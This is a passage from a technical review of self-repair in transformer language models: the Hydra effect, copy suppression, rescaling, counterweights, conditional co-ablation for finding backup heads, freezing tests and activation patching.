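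They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last position with that layer's output on a different prompt, and averaged the results over 15 such replacements to reduce noise. They then compared every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after the replacement.

In McGrath and colleagues' examples, attention layer 20 increased its support for the answer after they removed attention layer 18, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. In the intact model, late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. These layers lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the answer was gone.

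In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer with a direct effect of 10 would lower the logit by about 3. The relationship was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the response to ablating that layer came from MLPs lowering the answer's logit by less, and very little came from attention layers taking over.

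### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why one attention head lowers the correct answer's logit. The head is L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), and is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit.

Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and". Earlier components may predict "love" because the word has already occurred. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On most text, this improves the model's predictions. On IOI, the correct answer is a name that has already occurred, so the head lowers the correct answer's logit.

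The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write after attending to each word in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of the words, the word itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text remained.

A suppressing head like L10H7 produces self-repair without another component replacing the lost one. Once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", L10H7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total repair.

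When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore weakens the negative heads' suppression and strengthens the backup heads' copying, and both changes raise the correct name's logit.

The signal that controls the backup heads is still unclear. McDougall and colleagues tested the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the right name's logit. When they removed only that part from what the later heads received, most of the backup heads hardly changed, so those heads must be responding to something else in the name movers' output.

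Compensation can also hide the effect of removing a suppressor. When L10H7 is ablated, more of the copied prediction reaches L11H10, the other negative head, which then suppresses it more. Ablating L10H7 alone will therefore often make copy suppression look weaker than it is.

### Single heads on ordinary text

IOI sentences and factual prompts are narrow tests, and removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda instead removed one head at a time on general text, by replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. For Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, they used a million tokens of The Pile, its training data. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

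Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several families and sizes of model, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads with a large direct effect showed no clear relationship between that effect and the drop in performance after ablation. An average over many prompts can therefore be a poor guide to the effect on any one prompt.

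Part of the repair came from a step that interpretability work often ignores. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor $S$, which is proportional to the length of the vector. This step belongs to LayerNorm, the model's normalisation. A head's output tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector and reduces the factor to $S'$. The division then makes everything that remains slightly larger:

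$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, the intact logit is 15 and the scaling ratio is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The drop is less than half the direct effect, even though no other component has responded. If the intact logit were 30, removing the head would raise the logit by 0.09.

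Rushing and Nanda could isolate this in the last layer of Pythia models. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in each layer of these models, so only the final normalisation comes after the last heads. For one such head, the ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of the selected tokens with resampling, 98.75% with mean replacement and 100% with zeroing. Zeroing can greatly change the vector's length, which is another reason to avoid it.

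Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting each token's figure to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restores 60% of the direct effect, for example, 30% of the direct effect is half of the repair. They regard the figure as a rough sign that rescaling matters, not a precise estimate.

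Rescaling affects accuracy less than it affects the logits. It multiplies all the logits by nearly the same factor, so it rarely changes which one is highest and rarely corrects a prediction that the ablation made wrong.

Part of the compensation came from a small number of MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head. Each MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of cases a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. These neurons typically had a negative direct effect that became less negative after the ablation, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. For the head Rushing and Nanda examined most closely, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens.

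Rushing and Nanda don't estimate the overall share of self-repair these neurons account for, because small changes in the set-up could alter it. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but these changes largely cancelled out. They conclude that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Dormant backups or standing opposition

The word "backup" suggests a component that stays idle until another one fails. Wang and colleagues describe their eight heads roughly this way, and McGrath and colleagues write of "actively self-repairing computations". It is hard to see why training would produce such components, since no part of a model is missing in normal use.

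Rushing and Nanda discuss one possible explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that many layers reduce whatever error remains in the prediction carried by the residual stream. The first head able to move a name does so, which leaves no error for later heads with the same ability to correct. If the first head is missing, the error remains and a later head moves the name instead. In support, they fed the backup name movers the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to move names. The backups also move names on some ordinary text in the intact model. However, the model doesn't seem to compensate at all for the loss of heads that perform some basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token.

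Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components already oppose the ablated one in the intact model, and that removing it releases them rather than recruiting them. They say researchers mistook this for a response to damage because an ablation compares only two states, with the component and without it. That comparison can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that changes in proportion to its input.

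They therefore vary the strength of the intervention. Their task is to judge whether a statement is true or false, and every true statement has a false partner that differs only in the claimed fact. If a neuron outputs $a$ on the current statement and $a'$ on its partner, they write

$$m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a, \qquad \lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $v$ is the value that the researcher forces on the neuron and $\lambda$ is the dose. Suppose the neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. Leaving it at 6 gives $\lambda = 1$. Setting it to 4, halfway between, gives $\lambda = 0$ and removes the information about which statement this is. Setting it to 2 gives $\lambda = -1$, the value for the opposite answer.

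Setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -2$, which in this example sends a stronger "false" signal than a false statement would, rather than removing the neuron's signal. Mean replacement gives $\lambda$ near 0 on average if the reference texts contain both classes equally, but the dose can be far from 0 on individual pairs. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. With resampling from the same task, the dose depends on whether the other statement is true or false.

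They tested four instruction-tuned models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. In each, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons. Giving the core its value from the opposite statement reduced the model's margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 53% to 57%. They then measured the contribution $E$ of later units, mostly single MLP neurons, at different doses of the core. A positive $E$ means that the unit supports the right verdict. Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, they found that

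$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

"Own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. If $\gamma$ is positive, the contribution falls with the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a relay (unrelated to relay tokens).

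For example, one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has the fitted line $E = -1.78 - 1.16\lambda$ on true statements. It lowers the margin by 2.94 in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$), by 2.36 at $\lambda = 0.5$, and by 1.78 at $\lambda = 0$. An ablation that removed the core's information would therefore show 1.16 of self-repair from this neuron, even though the neuron would still push the margin away from the right answer.

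### How strong the evidence for counterweights is

Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit, with two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and a backup name mover had the next steepest, at −0.127. L11H10, the other negative head, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled L10H7.

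In tests of one prominent counterweight in each of three models, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change, and at most 0.6% within the natural range of doses. Several counterweights also switched from opposition to support at stronger doses, which rescaling can't cause. These results are compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30% figure because deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, while exchanging a neuron's value for another natural one doesn't necessarily do so.

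There is good evidence that many later units respond gradually to the core, but the evidence for the exact form of the response is weaker. A curve predicted the responses at the two extra doses, which lay between the fitted ones, better than the straight line did. Outside the natural range, the responses level off and the law fails. The fits also use averages over hundreds of statements, so many sudden switches at different doses could produce a smooth slope.

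The main experiments cover only one kind of question, with the answer at one position. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components. On IOI, leaving the intact model out of the fit changed which heads passed the test. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that some components may really be idle until an ablation activates them.

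The word "counterweight" can also mislead. A negative slope shows that a component contributes more when the core contributes less, not that it opposed the right answer in the intact model. L10H0 is one of the seven heads with a negative slope, but Wang and colleagues found that this head, the third name mover, promotes the right name. A head with $E = 0.5 - 0.5\lambda$ would contribute nothing in the intact model and 0.5 once the core's information was gone, so it would count as a counterweight and also fit the usual description of a dormant backup.

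The two accounts are closer on IOI than they first appear. McDougall and colleagues had already shown that the name movers' output turns the backup heads' attention away from names. Ahmad and colleagues are right that this influence exists in the intact model, but removing it still lets the backup heads supply the right name.

### Reading the drop that remains

Two invented models illustrate the practical difference between recruitment and relaxation. In both, head A has a direct effect of 2.0, and removing it lowers the logit by 0.6.

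| | Head A | Later component | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, intact | +2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Recruitment, A removed | 0 | +1.4 | 1.4 |
| Relaxation, intact | +2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Relaxation, A removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With recruitment, the drop of 0.6 greatly understates A's contribution, because the intact model got all of its support for the answer from A. The small drop also shows redundancy, since the later component can supply most of that support alone. With relaxation, 0.6 accurately measures A's net contribution to the output, and the direct effect of 2.0 is misleading because it leaves out the opposition A triggered. Nothing in this model can replace A, so the answer has no support left after the ablation.

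When a later component's contribution increases after the ablation, a researcher can check its new value as well as the size of the change. The component may be a backup for the ablated one if its contribution is now clearly positive. If the contribution has only become less negative, calling the component a backup would be a mistake.

Even a positive contribution doesn't necessarily indicate a backup if the ablation inserts the opposite answer. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin on true statements by 1.42 in the intact model and raised it by 0.47 when the core took its value from the false partner. The neuron opposes the core, so it helps the right answer only when the core supports the wrong one. Its fitted contribution at $\lambda = 0$ was still −0.33, so it isn't a backup.

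A large drop is the loss that remains after compensation, so the component's direct effect may have been larger. But the drop can also exceed the direct effect, because relays and downstream breakage add to it. In Mistral-7B, 8 of the 19 responsive units were relays, which contribute less when the core's signal weakens. A head with a modest direct effect can cause a large drop if many later components depend on it.

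When an ablation hides an attention target, later components can rescale, stop suppressing an answer or use other clues, but this self-repair can't restore information that only the target held.

Rushing and Nanda think incomplete repair is often tolerable for a researcher who only wants to know which components matter. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stay near the top of the list even when repair greatly reduces their measured effect. The ranking is less reliable for borderline components and for those whose loss the rest of the network repairs almost completely. A researcher can measure a direct effect without these complications by holding all later components and the normalisation factor at their intact values during the ablation. To find out whether a later component takes over, the researcher has to disable it too, which is how Gong and colleagues search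 for backups.

### Recovery after further training

All of this compensation happens while the model's weights stay fixed. Further training after an ablation changes the weights, so it instead tests whether the network can learn to do the task without the removed component.

Suppose removing a head lowers accuracy from 90% to 30%, and a short period of training brings it back to 88%. The recovery alone can't show whether the model strengthened a weak route that already existed or learned a new one. It also doesn't show that the model had a working backup when the head was removed, because with one, accuracy wouldn't have fallen to 30%.

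Voita and colleagues kept training their translation model while they pruned it, so its small loss in performance isn't evidence of self-repair. To separate self-repair from retraining, a researcher would need to record the score immediately after removing a component, before any weights change, and again after training.

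## Removing components together to find backups

A researcher who already suspects that one component compensates for the loss of another can test this by removing both and computing the interaction. Usually, though, the researcher has only the performance drop from one ablation and has to search for the other component.

### Testing pairs

Researchers can test a small group of components pair by pair. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for MLPs 0 to 3 of GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. The score is the average logit of the endings above 32 minus the average logit of the rest. To ablate an MLP, they replaced its output with its average output over prompts whose first year ended in 01.

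Hanna and colleagues traced this circuit in 2023 and described the early MLPs as a chain in which each one relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. In a pure chain, every dependent pair would have a negative interaction.

| Pair of MLPs | Interaction |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 |

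Removing MLP 1 alone lowers the score by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 alone lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107. Once MLP 1 is gone, the drop from removing MLP 2 rises from 0.517 to 0.733, so each partly compensates for the loss of the other. The last row is harder to interpret because, in the chain account, MLP 3 also relies on MLP 2. Two components can both depend on each other and overlap, and the interaction measures only the net effect.

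Negative interactions also vary in degree. The strongest of the 36 negative pairs on the IOI task is between L8H6, an S-Inhibition head, and L5H5, an earlier head that helps detect the repeated name. Removing L5H5 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.08. Removing it when L8H6 is already gone still lowers the logit difference by 0.58, though it would have no effect if L5H5 acted only through L8H6. The remainder arises because L5H5 feeds into several S-Inhibition heads. Its interactions with all four of them sum to −1.01, so nearly all of its effect may pass through them if the four reductions simply add.

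### Two kinds of IOI backup

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured each of the eight backup name movers in the intact model and again with all three name movers ablated. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names.

| Backup head | Drop in the intact model | Drop once the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| L10H1 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
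| L9H0 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| L9H7 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| L11H9 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| L10H6 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| L10H2 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| L11H2 | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Although the first three heads attend and copy much as the name movers do, each has about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. They work in parallel with the name movers and do not compensate for their removal. But L10H2's effect is six times as large once the name movers are removed, and L11H2 switches from hurting the right answer to helping it. Selecting backups by their resemblance to the name movers would include the first three heads and miss L10H2, which attends equally to both names.

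Each figure comes from removing one backup while the other seven were still working. If several of them can replace one another, the figures will understate their combined effect.

### Why testing every set is infeasible

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Gong and colleagues report that removing each head in turn on 48 prompts took 2.9 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, removing every pair in turn would take about three and a half minutes. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and a slower forward pass, so removing each of its 523,776 pairs would take about a day.

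Testing pairs is therefore feasible, but it can miss redundancy among three or more components. If a model has three identical routes and any one is enough, removing any two changes nothing. Every pair then has an interaction of 0, and only removing all three reveals the dependence.

Testing every set of heads soon becomes impossible as the sets get larger. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads, which could all be tested in under three hours. But the name movers and their backups total eleven heads, and testing all of the roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of that size would take about six million years. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that exact search is infeasible for current models and suggest grouping components by function first. The IOI researchers found the backups this way because they already had a reason to remove the three name movers together.

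### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues make the search tractable by looking only for backups to a set of components that the researcher supplies, called the primary set. Their method, conditional co-ablation, removes the primary set and looks for other components that become more important. On the IOI task, the primary set is the three name movers and the candidates are the other 141 heads.

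The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the intact model, then remove each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
2. Remove the whole primary set at once and record the new logits, which serve as the reference for the next step.
3. Keep the primary set removed, remove each candidate in addition, and record the further change.
4. Subtract the size of each candidate's first effect from the size of its second, and rank the candidates by the difference.

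Write $z$ for the intact logits and $z_M$ for the logits after removing a set $M$. For a candidate $u$ and primary set $S$, the two effects and the score are

$$\delta_u = z - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}},$$
$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

The measure of size, $\mathcal{E}$, is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities $p_i$ and averaged over prompts:

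$$\mathcal{E}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2\Big], \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i .$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and the variance is correctly zero in that case. The weights make changes to likely words count more than changes to words the model would never choose.

Suppose there are three possible next words, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If removing a head changes only the first word's logit, by an amount $d$, the variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times d^2 = 0.24d^2$. A head that changes it by 0.5 in the intact model and by 1.5 without the primary set has effects of 0.06 and 0.54, so its growth is 0.48. A head that changes it by 2 in both conditions has a larger effect each time, 0.96, but its growth is 0.

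The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so the method works on tasks without one. But the score ignores the direction of a head's effect, so a head whose removal becomes more helpful after the primary set is removed can rank as high as a backup.

Scoring the 141 candidates takes 283 runs of the prompt set beyond the intact one. Because the primary set goes all at once, the second effect also includes interactions among more than two components. If $S$ contains two heads, $s_1$ and $s_2$, the change in the candidate's effect is

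$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = I_{u,s_1} + I_{u,s_2} + I_{u,s_1,s_2}.$$

The first two terms are the pairwise interactions. The last is the effect that appears only when all three heads are missing. With three identical routes, both pairwise terms are 0 and the last term equals the whole effect, so the method would find the third route if the researcher supplied the other two. The method does not measure the terms separately, and they can cancel one another.

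### Why the intact model can hide a backup

A cheaper search would look for backups in the intact model alone. Gong and colleagues prove that some searches of this kind must fail, by constructing a small model with a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$. The primary set sends a signal $q$, which is 1 when the set is present and 0 when it is gone. Both $b$ and $n$ have an activation of 1, and removing either sets its activation to 0. The model supports the right answer with strength

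$$q + (1-q)\,a_b ,$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation. The irrelevant component doesn't appear in the formula.

| | Nothing else removed | $b$ removed | $n$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary set present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary set removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

While the primary set is present, the factor $(1-q)$ is 0, so the backup's activation doesn't affect the output. The two components then have the same activation, and removing either one alone has no effect. Small changes to either activation don't change the output either, so gradient-based methods can't tell the components apart. In the second row, removing $b$ destroys the answer, while removing $n$ still has no effect.

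The proof applies only to scores built from these three measurements of a single component. Relations between components in the intact model can still help identify backups. On the IOI task, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers, and this identified the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did. Ranking them by attention to the right name worked slightly better, but it requires knowing in advance what a name mover attends to. Real backups are seldom completely dormant, as the table of eight heads showed.

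### Recovering the IOI backups

GPT-2 small is a good test because its backups are already known. In the runs of Gong and colleagues, who removed heads by zeroing them, the logit difference fell as follows from 2.57:

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers leaves a logit difference of 2.29. Removing the backups as well lowers it by another 1.02, compared with 0.30 when the name movers are intact, so the two groups are redundant with each other. Neither group shows redundancy by itself, since removing all its members together lowers the logit difference by close to the sum of their individual drops.

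Gong and colleagues then hid the backup labels and ranked the 141 candidates. They measured each ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard score from the intact model, a gradient-based estimate of importance, reached 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, scored only 0.758 because heads that had been important all along ranked near the top.

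Comparing the two conditions seems to matter more than how importance is measured, since applying the same subtraction to the gradient-based estimate raised its score from 0.665 to 0.938. Replacing outputs with means or resampled outputs instead of zeros also made little difference to conditional co-ablation, which scored 0.974 with means and 0.961 with resampled outputs.

Even with an AUC of 0.941, the top of the list contains many errors, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups. Four of them ranked in the top eight and six in the top twenty. The ranking therefore suggests which components may be backups but doesn't confirm that they are. Ranking by the ratio of the two effects instead of their difference put all eight in the top twenty, but the ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

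The labels are a further concern because the original researchers chose them by removing the name movers, much as the new method does. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to make a second list of five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the answer. Three of the five were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation ranked these five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing heads one at a time.

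To check that the method wasn't responding to damage in general, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most like the name movers in depth, harm to the task and size of the change to the output. Using each of the 16 closest matches as the primary set gave an average AUC of about 0.40. The backups become important specifically when the name movers are removed.

### The freezing test

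Growth in a component's effect shows that the model relies on it more. It doesn't establish that the component's response to the ablation is what preserved performance. The freezing test addresses this by preventing the response. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at the outputs they had produced on the same prompts in the intact model. Writing $m$ for the logit difference, the repair carried by a component or set $u$ is

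$$\text{repair}(u) = m(\text{remove } S) - m(\text{remove } S,\ \text{freeze } u).$$

Freezing the eight backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response to the ablation made up for part of the loss. Removing them lowered it by more, 1.02, because removal also takes away what they contributed before the ablation.

The backups are not the whole explanation, however. Before and after the name movers' removal, the direct contributions to the logit difference were:

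| Heads | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The documented backups gained 1.11 and the other 133 heads gained 1.17, so the backups account for about half of the compensation among attention heads. The other heads include the two negative name movers, whose suppression weakens after this ablation.

Freezing alone can't distinguish that kind of relaxation from a takeover. In the invented example used earlier to define self-repair, removing head A raised head B's contribution from +0.2 to +0.8 and an MLP's from −0.9 to −0.3. If nothing else responds, the two tests give these results once A is gone:

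| Component | Loss from freezing | Loss from removing |
|---|---|---|
| Head B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| MLP | 0.6 | −0.3 |

Both components contribute equally to the repair, but only head B supports the answer, and removing the MLP would improve the score. The growth score separates them because the size of B's effect rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while the MLP's falls from 0.9 to 0.3. To claim that a component is a backup, a researcher therefore needs to show that the score drops both when the component is removed and when it is frozen.

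The size of a freezing loss is also a poor guide to which heads are the backups. Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation caused a loss of 0.90, more than freezing the eight documented backups did, although only four heads were on both lists. Freezing eight heads chosen by the gradient-based estimate caused a loss of 1.36, and none of them was a documented backup. Some of the extra loss may come from undocumented heads that take part in the repair.

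Gong and colleagues also scaled the name movers' outputs down in steps of a quarter instead of removing them all at once. With each step, the average drop from removing one backup rose, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are nearly equal, which agrees with the gradual responses that Ahmad and colleagues found, and there is no sign of a switch that turns on when the name movers fail.

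### Evidence beyond one circuit

No other circuit has a comparable list of known backups, so Gong and colleagues used the freezing test as a substitute. They took four groups of heads in GPT-2 small as primary sets and tested each with three forms of prompt. In each of the 12 cases, they compared every candidate's growth with the repair it carried on separate prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 cases but averaged only 0.123 across all 12. One likely reason is that suppressing heads can carry a lot of repair while their own effects shrink, so the growth score ranks them near the bottom.

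In eight other models, of up to 8 billion parameters, they removed four induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and then ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. In every model, removing these ten hurt copying more than removing ten random heads. But in three of the eight, removing ten heads chosen by their single-removal effects hurt it even more. Any set of heads whose removal does a lot of damage would also score well on this test, so it gives weak evidence that the chosen heads are backups.

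### Removing a community of heads

Heads can also be grouped by their weights before ablation. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the Wang who led the IOI study) scored how closely the directions each component writes to in the residual stream match the directions each later component reads from. An algorithm that looks for densely connected groups then divided most of GPT-2 small's heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, although the calculation used only the model's weights.

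To test it, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. The first block is unpredictable, but a model that copies can predict the second. The copying score is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. Wang ablated a head by fixing its attention-weighted value at the average over ordinary text. This is mean replacement, which differs from the freezing test above.

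| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Share of the copying score lost |
|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 60.8% |
| All 30 heads in the community | 94.7% |
| 30 random heads, matched by layer (median of 5 sets) | 1.9% |

The community clearly matters for copying, and Wang reports that the result holds in six models, from GPT-2 small to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. Removing any one of the other 25 heads alone has almost no effect, and Wang concludes that these heads contain redundant mechanisms.

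The three figures aren't enough to settle that, because the interaction also depends on the effect of removing only the other 25 heads together. If that lowered the copying score by 5%, the interaction would be 94.7 − 60.8 − 5 = +28.9 points, a sign of redundancy. If it lowered the score by 34%, the interaction would be about zero, and the two groups' contributions would just add up. A 70% drop would make the interaction −36.1, which could mean that the 25 heads provide something the induction heads need. Removing any one of the 25 alone has little effect, but that doesn't distinguish these cases, since small effects can add up and heads that provide the same thing can replace one another.

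In larger models, a community can contain more than half of a layer's heads. The layer then has too few other heads for a control set of equal size, so Wang also reports controls matched only by total size. Wang removed only one of the five communities, so the experiment doesn't show how much removing the other four would have affected copying.

### When joint removals mislead

The performance floor that makes unrelated parts look dependent can also hide a real backup. Suppose removing A lowers accuracy from 90% to 30%, and guessing would give 25%. Removing B as well can lower accuracy by at most 5 more points unless the model does worse than guessing. If removing B alone lowers accuracy by 10 points, the interaction is then negative even when B is a backup for A.

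A similar distortion can occur well above the floor, because the interaction depends on the scale of the score. For example, two unrelated ablations might each halve the probability of the right answer, from 0.8 to 0.4, and together reduce it to 0.2. The drops in probability are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives an interaction of −0.2, but the drops in log-probability are 0.69, 0.69 and 1.39 nats, which gives an interaction of zero. An interaction whose sign changes between reasonable scores is weak evidence for either redundancy or dependence.

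Weakening the primary set instead of removing it can keep performance above the floor. On the IOI task, the backups' effects had grown measurably by the time the name movers had lost a quarter of their output.

Removing many components can damage the model in ways unrelated to the behaviour. Gong and colleagues show why the largest joint drop is a bad criterion for choosing backups. They removed the name movers and eight other heads, then measured accuracy on the IOI task and how far the model's predictions shifted on unrelated text.

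| Eight heads removed with the name movers | IOI accuracy | Shift on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 71.4% | 0.09 |
| Top eight by growth | 77.9% | 0.14 |
| Next eight by growth | 55.2% | 0.86 |
| Top eight by the gradient-based estimate | 18.0% | 0.47 |

The two most destructive choices of components to remove also did the most harm elsewhere. Random sets of the same size are a useful control here too, because removing all the components in a random set together caused a drop roughly equal to the sum of the drops from removing each one separately.

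Removing more components doesn't always cause a larger drop, either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 26 heads of the IOI circuit, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and then all 144 heads in the model, which lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone, because without the circuit those heads push the model towards the wrong name. The interaction of about −2.5 resembles strong serial dependence, but in a simple chain the second ablation would have no effect, whereas here its effect reverses.

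The result still depends on the primary set, which the researcher has to choose. On the IOI task, conditional co-ablation worked well even with an incomplete set, reaching an AUC of 0.94 from a single name mover. Including irrelevant heads did more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Using the S-Inhibition heads as the primary set gave an AUC of 0.688, even though they belong to the same circuit as the name movers.

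The ablation method can also affect the result. Gong and colleagues zeroed heads, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced their outputs with those from other sentences, so their figures for individual backups are not directly comparable. A search that finds no backup has tested only one primary set under one kind of ablation, and another part of the network may still compensate when a different set is removed.

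## Comparing removal with restoration

Most of the tests so far remove something from a working model, so they can miss a redundant component unless the researcher also removes whatever replaces it. In a restoration test, the researcher starts from a run that gives the wrong answer, puts back one component's normal output, and checks whether the right answer returns. This can reveal a redundant component without the researcher having to find its replacement.

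### One prompt pair, two directions

The comparison needs two prompts that differ in the information of interest. On the IOI task, the clean prompt might be the usual sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt the same sentence with three unrelated names. The researcher runs the model on both and saves every component's output.

Noising repeats the clean run but gives one component its output from the corrupted run. Denoising repeats the corrupted run but gives one component its output from the clean run. Later components recompute in both cases. Write $Y$ for the score, with one subscript for the component and another for the rest of the run, where 1 means clean and 0 means corrupted:

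$$\text{removal effect} = Y_{11} - Y_{01}, \qquad \text{restoration effect} = Y_{10} - Y_{00}.$$

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Both results depend on the rest of the run. A component that restores the answer also relies on everything the two prompts share. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", neither test will find the components that make the model answer with a country, because those components do the same thing on both prompts.

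The terms "sufficient" and "necessary" are used inconsistently, so it is safer to check which run supplied the replacement. For example, a figure caption in the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses "sufficient" for noising and "necessary" for denoising.

### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a small circuit in which components A and B feed C, and only C affects the output. If C needs both inputs (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't recover it because the other is still corrupted. If one input is enough (an OR gate), corrupting A or B alone does no harm, and restoring either recovers the behaviour. One pass of noising (corrupting each component in turn) therefore finds all three components in the AND circuit but only C in the OR circuit. Denoising (restoring each in turn)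 does the reverse. The forum post *how to think about activation patching* gives a typical case of the OR pattern, in which many heads encode the same information and its effect on the output quickly saturates.

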